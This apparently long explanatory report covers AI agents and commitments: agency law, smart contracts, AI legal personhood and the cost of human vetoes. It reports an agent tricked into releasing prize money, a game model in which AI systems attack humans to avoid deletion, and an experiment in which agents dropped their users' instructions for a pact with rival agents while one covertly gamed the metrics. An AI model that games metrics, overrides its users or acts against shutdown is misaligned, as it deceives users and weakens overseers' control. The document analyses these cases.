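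These laws mostly treat software as a tool, so whatever it does counts as its user's act. By contrast, under the common law of agency, a human representative such as a broker or employee can bind the principal to a deal only if the representative had authority to make it or appeared to have it.

Courts don't generally apply agency law to programs. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law: "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment adds that programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt takes "at present" to mean that better technology could lead to a different rule, and notes that legal scholars disagree about whether it should.

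An agent's authority covers more than explicit instructions. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that has been unreliable. If it spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and owes the principal the extra $50. But outsiders can't see private instructions, so agency law also recognises apparent authority. If a company gives someone the title and business cards of a vice-president, outsiders can hold the company to the contracts that a vice-president would normally sign.

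The table compares the two theories in the loading-slot example, where the freight company's limit is $100 a slot.

| Deal | If the software is a tool | If it is an agent with limited authority |
|---|---|---|
| $90 a slot | The company must pay | The company must pay |
| $110 a slot, and the warehouse can't know the limit | The company must pay | The company must pay if it made the agent appear to have authority |
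| $110 a slot, and the warehouse knows the limit | The company must pay unless a rule such as article 8 protects it | The company owes nothing |

The promise belongs to the company under both theories, but the theories differ over how far it extends. When a human agent exceeds both actual and apparent authority, the outsider can't enforce the deal against the principal but can usually sue the agent, who implicitly guaranteed that the authority existed. A software agent couldn't pay, so the outsider would bear the loss, which is a good reason to prefer the tool theory. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems become hardest to control, because that law presumes that the system itself bears some responsibility.

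The tool theory has its own difficulty with vague instructions. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, without choosing the products, suppliers or terms. *Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes Lauren Scholz's argument that instructions this vague don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. The usual reply is that contract law goes largely by outward conduct. Someone who signs a contract without reading it has still agreed to it, and sending out an agent to make deals likewise gives other people reason to rely on the user.

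Agency law is more helpful for the relationship between user and agent. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that supplies the agent has an arrangement with the seller. The user must pay the $450 under either theory. But a human agent who did this would have broken a duty of loyalty, which a tool does not have. A sensible combination would use the tool theory to protect outsiders and borrow from agency law to decide what the supplier owes the user.

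### An absurd price and a wrong fare

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an error by Quoine cut its platform off from outside price data. The platform's software then wrongly calculated that some customers' collateral was too low and began buying ether with their bitcoin. The trading firm B2C2's program sold them ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price.

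Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and its program couldn't know anything in the relevant sense. The majority therefore examined what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback in case market data ran short. He hadn't expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake. The majority held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

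One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. The majority stressed that the programs in the case were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. Mance's test would be easier to apply to today's AI agents, because a company that deploys a language model may never have considered the price the model offers, and so may have no relevant belief to examine. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's approach, because it depends on what the other party should have known. The drafters of the Model Law also discussed a general rule for determining a user's state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

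In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but another page of the airline's website explained that the discount wasn't available after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information, and the tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

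The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently given false information, not that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. The case is often cited as proof that companies must honour their chatbots' promises, but that goes further than the tribunal's reasoning. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It does show that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its software for what a customer was told.

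### Building attribution into the technology

Legal attribution is of little use to a warehouse that can't find out whose agent it dealt with. Chan and colleagues propose solving this with identity binding, in which a service verifies the identity of a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the company's name and reveal it only in a dispute.

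Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, each of which would identify a single running instance of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. Identifying the instance matters because two copies of one model may be working for rival companies. An ID could carry certificates describing which tools the agent can use or how much autonomy it has. It would need cryptographic protection so that another agent couldn't copy it.

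Parts of this system already exist. Banks verify their customers, and many websites let users authorise software to act through their accounts. But these permissions generally work for one service at a time and can't link an agent's actions across services. No comparable system existed for agents dealing directly with each other when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. IDs carry risks too. Thieves could steal them, and leaked records could expose users with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

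Payment mandates deal with authority as well as identity. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, an open specification, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations. In the original version, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. A user who is present approves specific goods at a specific price, while one who will be away signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The signed records are evidence of what the user approved if there is a dispute later.

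A mandate could change the legal result in the loading-slot example. If the warehouse can read a signed limit of $100, it can't claim it reasonably believed the agent was free to pay $110. But a warehouse that knows the limit may hold out for the full $100, which would cost the freight company an extra $200 on 20 slots. A payment service could avoid this by checking the limit without showing it to the warehouse.

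A payment mandate is also much simpler than a commitment to act. It can prove that a company authorised its agent to spend $1,800. A signed promise to move on Sunday would prove who made it, but somebody would still have to check whether the company moved.

### Cases that strain the view

Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to limit the damage from many of the errors agents make when they exceed their instructions. A credit limit can block a purchase, and a bank can often reverse one. These protections would help a user whose agent overspent, like the one that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs in early 2025, but not a freight company whose agent had promised nine other companies that it would change protocols.

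Deciding who should be held responsible is harder when a stranger directs the agent. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who owned neither of two agents got them to exchange messages for days at their owners' expense. If a stranger used an agent this way to place an order, the Model Law's factors would conflict, because the owner deployed the agent but the stranger directed it and perhaps benefited. The seller would usually prefer to pursue the owner, who is easier to find. Holding owners responsible would give them a strong reason to secure their agents, but it could be harsh on an owner who had taken every reasonable precaution.

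**Agents that hire other agents.** Kolt explains that under agency law, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The first agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. That responsibility means little if the first agent is software. If one company runs the whole chain, the simplest solution is to attribute every agent's actions to that company. If the freight company's agent hires another firm's agent, each firm can be responsible for its own agent. An ID that connects each subagent to the agent that created it would make the chain easier to trace.

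Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, analyses such chains with Promise Theory, a method for describing systems made of independent parts. Its basic rule is that no agent can promise on behalf of another. An agent that receives a service is responsible for using it, because it could have refused the service or found an alternative. For example, if a language model recommends a bad purchase, the software that carries out the purchase is responsible for accepting the recommendation. Burgess holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible.

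The basic rule is compatible with attribution, although it seems to imply that an AI agent can't make promises for a company. Burgess uses "promise" for any signal of intended behaviour, so in his sense a door handle promises to open a door. His rule is about what an agent can control, while the law determines who must pay. A company can't guarantee every action of its agent, but it can promise in its own name to honour the agent's deals.

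Burgess goes further and suggests that responsibility could extend to the AI agents themselves where tracing it becomes impractical. Society might treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and later as a responsible individual. Difficulty in tracing the cause is a weak argument for holding agents responsible. Courts already make companies answer for products and employees without identifying the person whose decision caused the harm. Blaming the agent would also leave the victim with nobody who could pay compensation.

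If a human agent hides that they are acting for someone else, agency law lets the other party hold the agent to the deal. The other party can't do this with an AI agent whose operator is anonymous. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody buys the reservation, the restaurant has an empty table and may have nobody to charge.

Restaurants can respond by requiring a card number, so that a bank or customer is responsible for the booking. The freight companies could likewise reject an agent's signature until somebody had identified its owner or paid a deposit. A deposit works even if the owner stays anonymous, since whoever paid it will lose the money if the agent breaks the commitment. This is awkward for the view that commitments always belong to a person or company, because it suggests that the other side needs money it can claim and may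 not need to know whose money it is. Supporters can answer that the money still belongs to someone, at least until the law allows software to own it.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when nobody has broken a promise. Suppose the ten freight companies never sign a contract and all keep their old protocol. Together they get 120 when they could have had 200. Perfect records would show which company's agent made each choice, but no company has done anything wrong, so nobody owes the missing 80. The same is true when two million agents crash a ticket site by making one reasonable request each.

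Attributing commitments to people or companies can't fix such a failure afterwards, and attributing them to the agents instead wouldn't help, because the agents wouldn't have broken any promises either. The failure has to be prevented by an agreement, a platform's rules or regulation. Attribution does help a regulator identify which companies to bring together, and it allows those companies to sign, through their agents, an agreement that a court will enforce.

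## The view that an automated system can hold a commitment

A deposit can secure a promise even if nobody knows who paid it, so a reliable promise may not need an identifiable person behind it. Some people go further and say that an automated system can itself hold a commitment. This can mean that a program or device carries out a promise regardless of what anyone later wants, that an AI agent reliably keeps its word, or that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts in their own names. These claims need different evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

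### Code and hardware that carry out promises

Smart contracts can enforce an agreement without the third party that legal contracts depend on, as *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) explains. The freight companies could use a smart contract to hold their deposits:

1. The companies publish a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can rewrite it.
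2. Before Friday's deadline, each company's agent sends 13 to the program.
3. If any deposit is missing at the deadline, the program returns the rest.
4. If all ten have arrived, the program locks the money until Monday.
5. On Monday, the program receives a report of which companies moved. It refunds those companies and divides any forfeited deposits among them.

Once the money is locked, no company can withdraw it, even if its managers change their minds, and nobody has to go to court. In that practical sense, the program holds the commitment. But it guarantees only that a company will pay for staying, and a company that would rather lose 13 than move can still stay. The program can guarantee the promised act itself only when that act, such as swapping one digital asset for another, takes place on the ledger.

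*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists smart contracts and secure hardware among the tools that let people delegate commitments to non-human entities, including commitments that depend on events in the world. Relying on such events is a weakness because a smart contract has access only to what somebody records on the ledger. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that a credible commitment can still act on false inputs. If the other nine companies vote on whether the tenth has moved, they could falsely report that it stayed and share its deposit. An outside inspector wouldn't have that motive but might take a bribe.

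The people who run the ledger can also interfere. On many blockchains, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions chooses which to include and in what order. Sun and colleagues describe how these operators profit by inserting their own trades just before or after someone else's. An operator could cancel the whole agreement by holding back the tenth freight deposit until after the deadline, and a rival company might pay an operator to do this.

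The code may also contain mistakes. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, even though the program had followed its rules exactly. The following month, most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money. This showed that a commitment on a blockchain lasts only while enough people keep running the same rules. Many smart contracts are easier to change, because an administrator has a key that can replace the code.

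Secure hardware addresses a different problem, proving that a machine runs the program its owner has published. A protected part of the chip runs the program and signs a statement identifying it. This could supply the guarantee that program equilibria require. The protection isn't perfect, and in 2018 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's version of the technology. The owner can also unplug the machine, which would break a commitment to act but not a commitment to refrain from acting.

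Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee but is slower. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that existing methods could prove a neural network had produced a given output, but only for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and at 10 to 20 times the usual running time. Most systems instead check for cheating afterwards and penalise it. This fails if one successful cheat earns more than the penalty, and the researchers cite a $20 million loss from such an imbalance.

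People who think commitments always belong to a person or company can accept all of this. On their account, the freight companies made the promise and the program only carries it out. If the code fails, the program owes nobody anything, and the victims have to find a person or company to sue.

### An agent that keeps its word

An AI agent might also hold a commitment by having a stable disposition to do what it has said it will do. It wouldn't need legal status for this, just as a trustworthy friend doesn't need a contract. Other agents would only need good evidence that the disposition exists and will last.

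A record of kept promises is the obvious evidence that a system can hold a commitment, but a record from one kind of deal may not predict behavior in another. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 kept most of its promises in a game where it gained little by breaking them and almost none in a game where it gained a lot. Burgess defines trustworthiness as a record of keeping a specific promise, as judged by the receiver. A receiver with doubts can watch the agent more closely or arrange an alternative.

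A disposition can also fail under pressure. In November 2024, developers gave an agent called Freysa control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message trying to get the money released. After 481 failed attempts, one person got it to treat its command for sending money as a command for receiving it, and won about $47,000. An agent that refuses 481 times out of 482 is reliable enough for the freight companies' one-off move, but not for guarding money against people who can keep trying.

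Past behaviour is useful evidence only if the same agent will act next time, and "the same agent" is harder to define for software than for people. For example, if a freight agent promises on Friday that it will move on Sunday, and its company changes it on Saturday, it may be unclear whether the same agent is acting on Sunday.

| What the company does | What survives | What the other companies lose |
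|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent | The disposition and the memory of the promise, in every copy | Certainty about which copy will act |
| Replaces the model but keeps the memory | Knowledge of the promise | Evidence that the agent keeps its word |
| Erases the memory but keeps the model | The disposition | The agent's knowledge of its promise |
| Switches the agent off | At most a stored copy | Any action, unless somebody restarts the agent or does the job |

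Replacing the model can greatly change how cooperative a system is, since Affonso found that one of OpenAI's small models was far less cooperative than another. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the same problem with AI companions in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). A companion's character depends on both its chat history and the model, so a new model can respond very differently to the same history. Some users experience the change as the death of someone they loved.

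When a system is copied, it can be unclear whether the copies count as one agent or several. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals are best described as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. This test is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but two copies of a freight agent might each keep the same promise and book the same truck twice.

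Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to settle an agent's identity. The first gives each agent a permanent, non-transferable identifier and a financial stake. The second defines an agent by its role, so if a promise belongs to "the company's booking agent", whichever model takes over the role takes over the promise. The role-based approach handles updates better, but it gives up the idea that the promise rests on a particular agent's disposition. It also conflicts with Burgess's rule that no agent can promise for another, which would require the new model to accept the promise for itself.

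The company's control over its agent limits how far others can rely on the agent's character. Suppose an agent would keep its word 99% of the time if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that its company will switch it off or replace it with one that breaks the promise. The overall chance that the promise is kept is then about 89%, below the 94.5% that the freight companies need. Attributing the promise to the company avoids this problem, because the company still owes the penalty whatever it does to the agent.

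### Contract rights as a way to avoid conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, base their case for AI rights on human safety, whereas most such proposals start from the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Their argument concerns future AI systems with roughly human-level abilities, goals that differ from their owners' and some chance of escaping control. It doesn't depend on whether these systems are conscious.

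Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it, and has good reason to if another system would be more useful. The AI system can anticipate this and has reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems. "Attacking" means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes deleting an AI system as well as violence against people. The AI system's payoff comes first in each cell.

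| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI system wouldn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

A law against deleting AI systems would be at best a fragile solution to the problem. Suppose that under this law, an AI system that obeys its owner gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500 from its labour. Both sides prefer this arrangement, since the system would get only 1,000 by fighting and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. No division would work, because the AI system would need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans would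 need more than 3,000. The AI system would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a law that cost them money.

Trade could leave both sides better off, but only if each can trust the other to keep the deal. Suppose an AI system offers a vaccine design in return for computing power. If both sides keep the deal, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma. If a court can enforce the deal, a one-sided breach leaves each side with 2, so both do best by keeping it.

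Courts couldn't enforce a general peace agreement between humans and AI systems, because there might be no court left after a successful attack. But the two sides could make many small deals that a court can enforce, and an attack would end this trade for good. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each, a side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who harm them.

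They acknowledge that the resulting game is a stag hunt. If one side expects an attack, attacking is still its best response. Suppose each side must choose between trading and attacking at the start, trade would be worth V in total, and the other side chooses trade with probability p. Trading then yields pV and attacking yields 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better if

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

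When V is 5,001, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. When V is 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges, the required confidence falls to 50%, and when V is 10,000 it falls to 17%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack before it becomes the safer choice. Legal rights could also raise p directly, because granting them would publicly signal that humans intend to trade.

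The figure of 1,667 exchanges does not account for the chance that trade ends. If each exchange carries a 0.1% risk of being the last, the expected value of trade is only 3,000, and attacking has the higher payoff. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but that holds only if the discounting is mild. With these payoffs, trade is worth more than attacking only if the risk of ending is below 0.06% per exchange. Billions of small deals might meet that condition, since each would take very little time. The argument also requires that neither side know in advance which exchange will be the last, since a side that knew would have reason to attack before then.

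The model also treats all AI systems as one player. If there were a hundred independent systems, any of which could end trade by attacking, humans would need far more confidence in each, about 98% with V at 10,000, that it would keep trading. The argument for contract rights therefore has the same problem as the freight companies' protocol.

Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AI became better than people at every task. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might do better to take the energy for itself.

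Studies of human conflict give some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, these studies involved only humans, who cannot make thousands of copies of themselves as an AI system might.

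### Rights and duties that can be separated

Legal scholars took up AI personhood long before capable agents existed. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, called the question "only theoretical" at the time. According to *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, he first asked what the law might require before an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit, and then considered an AI that claimed constitutional rights. These are separate questions, since an entity could be fit to manage a fund without having any claim to free speech.

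In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White argued that artificial agents could be legal persons. Chopra later suggested, in a conference abstract published by the technology think tank IEET, that existing law might already allow some of them a "dependent" legal personality, like that of children and corporations, who need other people to act for them. But in a related paper, he concluded that the law can explain the contracts artificial agents make by attributing those contracts to the user, without treating the agents as persons. The case for personhood therefore has to rest on other grounds.

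Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. They compare it to property, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system could have the power to make contracts and the duty to pay damages without having the right to vote. Salib and Goldstein likewise want to give AI systems contract rights but not rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities.

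Maritime law provides a precedent. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can hear a claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can seize and sell the ship to pay the victims. None of this requires believing that the ship has a mind. Leibo and colleagues propose similar treatment for an AI system that pays its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize its money or revoke its registration.

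A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues object that this fails when the sponsor has died or can't be found, and they expect such cases to be common. A deposit can solve this problem for contracts. The ship model is more useful for accidents, because the victims never had the chance to ask for a deposit.

### Objections and replies

Even if the law let AI systems own property, they might not have enough to pay for a broken promise. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They cite the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners could give their slaves to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A similar limit for AI agents could leave other companies with large losses, since a broken promise can cost them far more than the fund holds.

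Salib and Goldstein argue that a system with property has something to lose, so a court can threaten it with fines of different sizes. The threat would deter the system only if it considers its finances when making decisions. In the contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models did respond to payments, but these were points in a game. An agent that aims only to finish its current task might ignore a fine. Seizing its money or cutting off its access would still limit the harm.

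Penalties are less of a deterrent to an agent that can copy itself and start again under a new identity. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a "phoenix company", which abandons its debts and reopens under another name. They suggest recording which agent created which, so that copies inherit a bad reputation. Even then, an agent with 13 units in a registered account and 50 hidden elsewhere can lose only the 13 units in the registered account.

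A company could avoid liability by giving a legally separate AI system very little money, having it make risky promises and keeping the profits. Some proposals would make this easier. A 2016 article from the Future of Life Institute suggested that it might eventually make sense to give AI systems a separate legal existence, with limited liability for their designers, manufacturers and owners.

However, limited liability doesn't have to come with the other rights. A law could let victims sue the AI system and still hold its owner fully responsible, which would give victims an extra source of compensation. Owners could still try to make their systems look ownerless, and a law that held only the AI system responsible when nobody could find its owner would reward those who succeeded.

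Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives contract and property rights to corporations, which are non-human entities whose goals conflict with other people's. But a corporation acts through human beings. If a court orders it to stop polluting, particular managers have to obey, and some may go to prison if they don't. An AI system that no person runs has no one in that position to carry out a court's order.

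Courts could still take the system's money, as they can sell a ship. They could also give orders to the companies it depends on. Leibo and colleagues note that only a few identifiable companies train the most expensive models, and those companies could refuse service to agents that a court has sanctioned. This might work well for agents that rent access to a model, but less well for those that run a downloaded model on their own hardware. People would still carry out the court's decisions, even if the law treated the AI system as the party that broke its promise.

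### What the law allows now

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI agents are not legal entities, and some legislatures have acted to keep it that way. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government from granting AI legal personhood in 2024. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but in 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality.

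An agent can control money without legally owning it. On a blockchain, any person or program with a valid key can move funds. The agent Freysa could release its prize money this way, but no court would have treated the agent as the owner, and it could not have sued the person who tricked it.

Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed an algorithm to manage a limited liability company. The company is a legal person that can own property and make contracts, and smart contracts can make its decisions. The software itself has no legal rights, and the 2021 statute allowed such a company to form only if people could update its smart contracts.

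## Whether a commitment can bind an agent and still leave a human in charge

Wyoming's requirement that people be able to update a company's smart contracts keeps people in charge, but it also gives others a reason to doubt the company's promises. If the owners can change the code on Saturday, a promise to act on Sunday holds only if they leave the code alone. More generally, Hammond and colleagues write that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives anyone who wants their promises believed a reason to hand control to an AI agent.

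The two views of commitment differ most sharply on whether an owner should be able to overrule its agent. If a commitment always belongs to a person or company, the owner can overrule the agent at any time and pay for the broken promise. People who think an automated system can hold a commitment reply that the payment may be too small or come too late, and that the other side often needs the promised act itself. An agent that its owner can't overrule is more likely to do what was promised, but nobody can stop it if the promise turns out to be a mistake.

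### What a rare veto costs

Suppose all ten freight agents have promised to move and will do so unless their owners veto the move at the last minute. Each owner vetoes 2% of the time, independently of the others. For any one company, the chance that the other nine agents all move is 0.98^9, or about 83%. That is above the 60% the company needs, so its agent should move. In a group of a hundred, the chance is 0.98^99, or about 14%, so the agent should stay.

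A large group of agents is much more likely to keep all its commitments if the agents' owners tend to veto together, for example in response to a security flaw in the protocol. If the owners always veto together, all the agents keep their commitments 98% of the time, whatever the size of the group.

Compensation could make joining safe again. Suppose an owner who vetoes must pay 12 to every company that moved in vain. A company that moves then gets 20 if nobody vetoes and 12 if another owner does, so it never does worse than by staying. A single veto costs the owner 108 in the group of ten and 1,188 in the group of a hundred. An agent with no assets or a company with little money can't guarantee such payments, so the guarantee has to come from a party with enough assets or insurance.

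The price also affects when an owner will use the veto. In the group of ten, an owner who vetoes is left with 12 − 108 = −96, so it will veto only if it would lose more than 96 by moving. It would still veto to prevent a disaster, but not over a minor regret. In the group of a hundred, the loss would have to exceed 1,176. That price may be reasonable if only the hundred companies are affected, since the other 99 lose even more in total when a move fails. But if a faulty agent is also about to harm outsiders, the price discourages its owner from using the veto to protect them.

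### A deal that the users didn't make

Anthropic has seen agents make a commitment at their users' expense. In its experiment, three agents were told to convert the same program into different languages. Agents running on Mythos 5 sometimes agreed to a tournament in which the agent whose version performed best would take over the codebase. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' original instructions.

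The losing agents probably didn't have the authority to do this. An instruction to convert a program into Go plausibly allows an agent to talk to its rivals, stop sabotaging them and wait, but it doesn't obviously allow the agent to abandon Go for good. In the agents' defence, only one version could run at a time, and hours of sabotage would have helped nobody. But a user might have chosen Go for a reason that a performance test doesn't measure, such as having a team that knows no other language.

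If the three users were colleagues, their manager could reverse the result. If they worked for separate companies, the Rust user might argue that the other agents had conceded on their users' behalf. That argument would be weak, because the Rust agent knew that the others had been instructed to use different languages. Under a rule like article 8 of the UN's Model Law, which protects users from some unexpected actions by their agents, the Rust user probably couldn't rely on the concession.

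The losing agents kept their word even though no court or deposit held them to it, which is some evidence that an agent's disposition can support a commitment. But to do so, they put a promise to another agent ahead of their users' instructions. Anthropic warns that gaining the benefits of autonomy reduces oversight and corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to accept correction. The agents could have avoided this conflict by stopping the sabotage, running the tournament and treating the result as a recommendation until their users approved it. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents did ask a human to step in.

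### Threats and races to commit first

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose one freight company irrevocably programs its agent to stay unless each of the other nine companies pays it 7. The others each gain 8 from a joint move, so each is still 1 better off paying than refusing. If they all pay, the first company ends up with 83 and the others with 13 each. The threat works only because the company can't withdraw it. If it could, the others could refuse to pay and expect it to move anyway, because it gains more by moving with them than by staying.

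Suppose two companies do this on the same night, before either hears about the other. The remaining eight each face demands totalling 14 for a gain of 8, so they refuse. Neither program can back down, and all ten companies stay at 12.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general danger for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will give in to a commitment it has learned about if it expects a better outcome from giving in than from resisting, no matter how the commitment came about. Each agent can therefore gain by committing before the others do, perhaps before it has thought the matter through. For example, two AI systems might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, then discover that they define "fair" differently. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that this would be a big problem, but he thought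 the stakes justified much more work on it.

An agent can make some threats unprofitable by refusing part of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one commits to demanding $6. If the other accepts with a probability just below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an equal split. This deters the demand only if the first agent expects it, and when deterrence fails, both agents get nothing about one time in six. The method also assumes that the agents agree on what is fair. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a more general solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

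### Automated deterrence and mistaken triggers

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Hammond and colleagues call the system largely irrevocable, but in Schwartz and Horowitz's account a person still had to decide whether to launch.

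A false alarm in 1983 showed why it matters to leave a human in charge. A Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a computer error and didn't pass it on. A system committed to retaliating automatically could have launched missiles.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing the human from the launch decision makes a nuclear threat more credible. They asked 800 British adults to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes with missiles or aircraft. Some read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others read that a computer would. Those who read about the computer rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO intervened this way. Of this group, 20% strongly opposed such an intervention, compared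 with 11% of those who read that Putin would decide.

This supports the concern that threats create an incentive to remove human control, but the wording probably contributed to the result, since it stated that a computer would decide instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz left that statement out of two later studies, one with 117 members of the UK Parliament, and describe the evidence across all three as "somewhat inconsistent". The studies also measured people's reactions to a story, and governments may act differently in a crisis.

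A credible threat may not make the other side back down either. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme.

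Payne also concludes that conflict escalates faster when both sides find each other credible, but the evidence for this is thin. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with high mutual credibility reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished the game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high mutual credibility, but their game lasted 40 turns.

Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. Suppose a hundred companies use the new freight protocol, and each agent is committed to leaving it as soon as any other agent does. If each independently has a 1% chance per month of leaving by mistake, at least one will do so in 63% of months, and the rest will follow. If the agents instead wait until five others have left, such mistakes will set off a collapse in only about 0.3% of months, but the agents will also react more slowly to a real failure.

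### Arrangements that keep some human control

Owners don't have to choose between an unlimited veto and none at all. The table compares five arrangements, which companies could also combine.

| Arrangement | Why others can rely on the promise | What the owner can still do | Who pays if the owner backs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped deposit | Breaking the promise forfeits money | Veto at a known price | The owner, up to the cap |
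| Approval above a set value | A person has agreed to it | Refuse before the agent commits | The owner, once it has approved |
| Timed withdrawal | It becomes binding at a known time | Withdraw freely until then | Nobody before the deadline, the owner after it |
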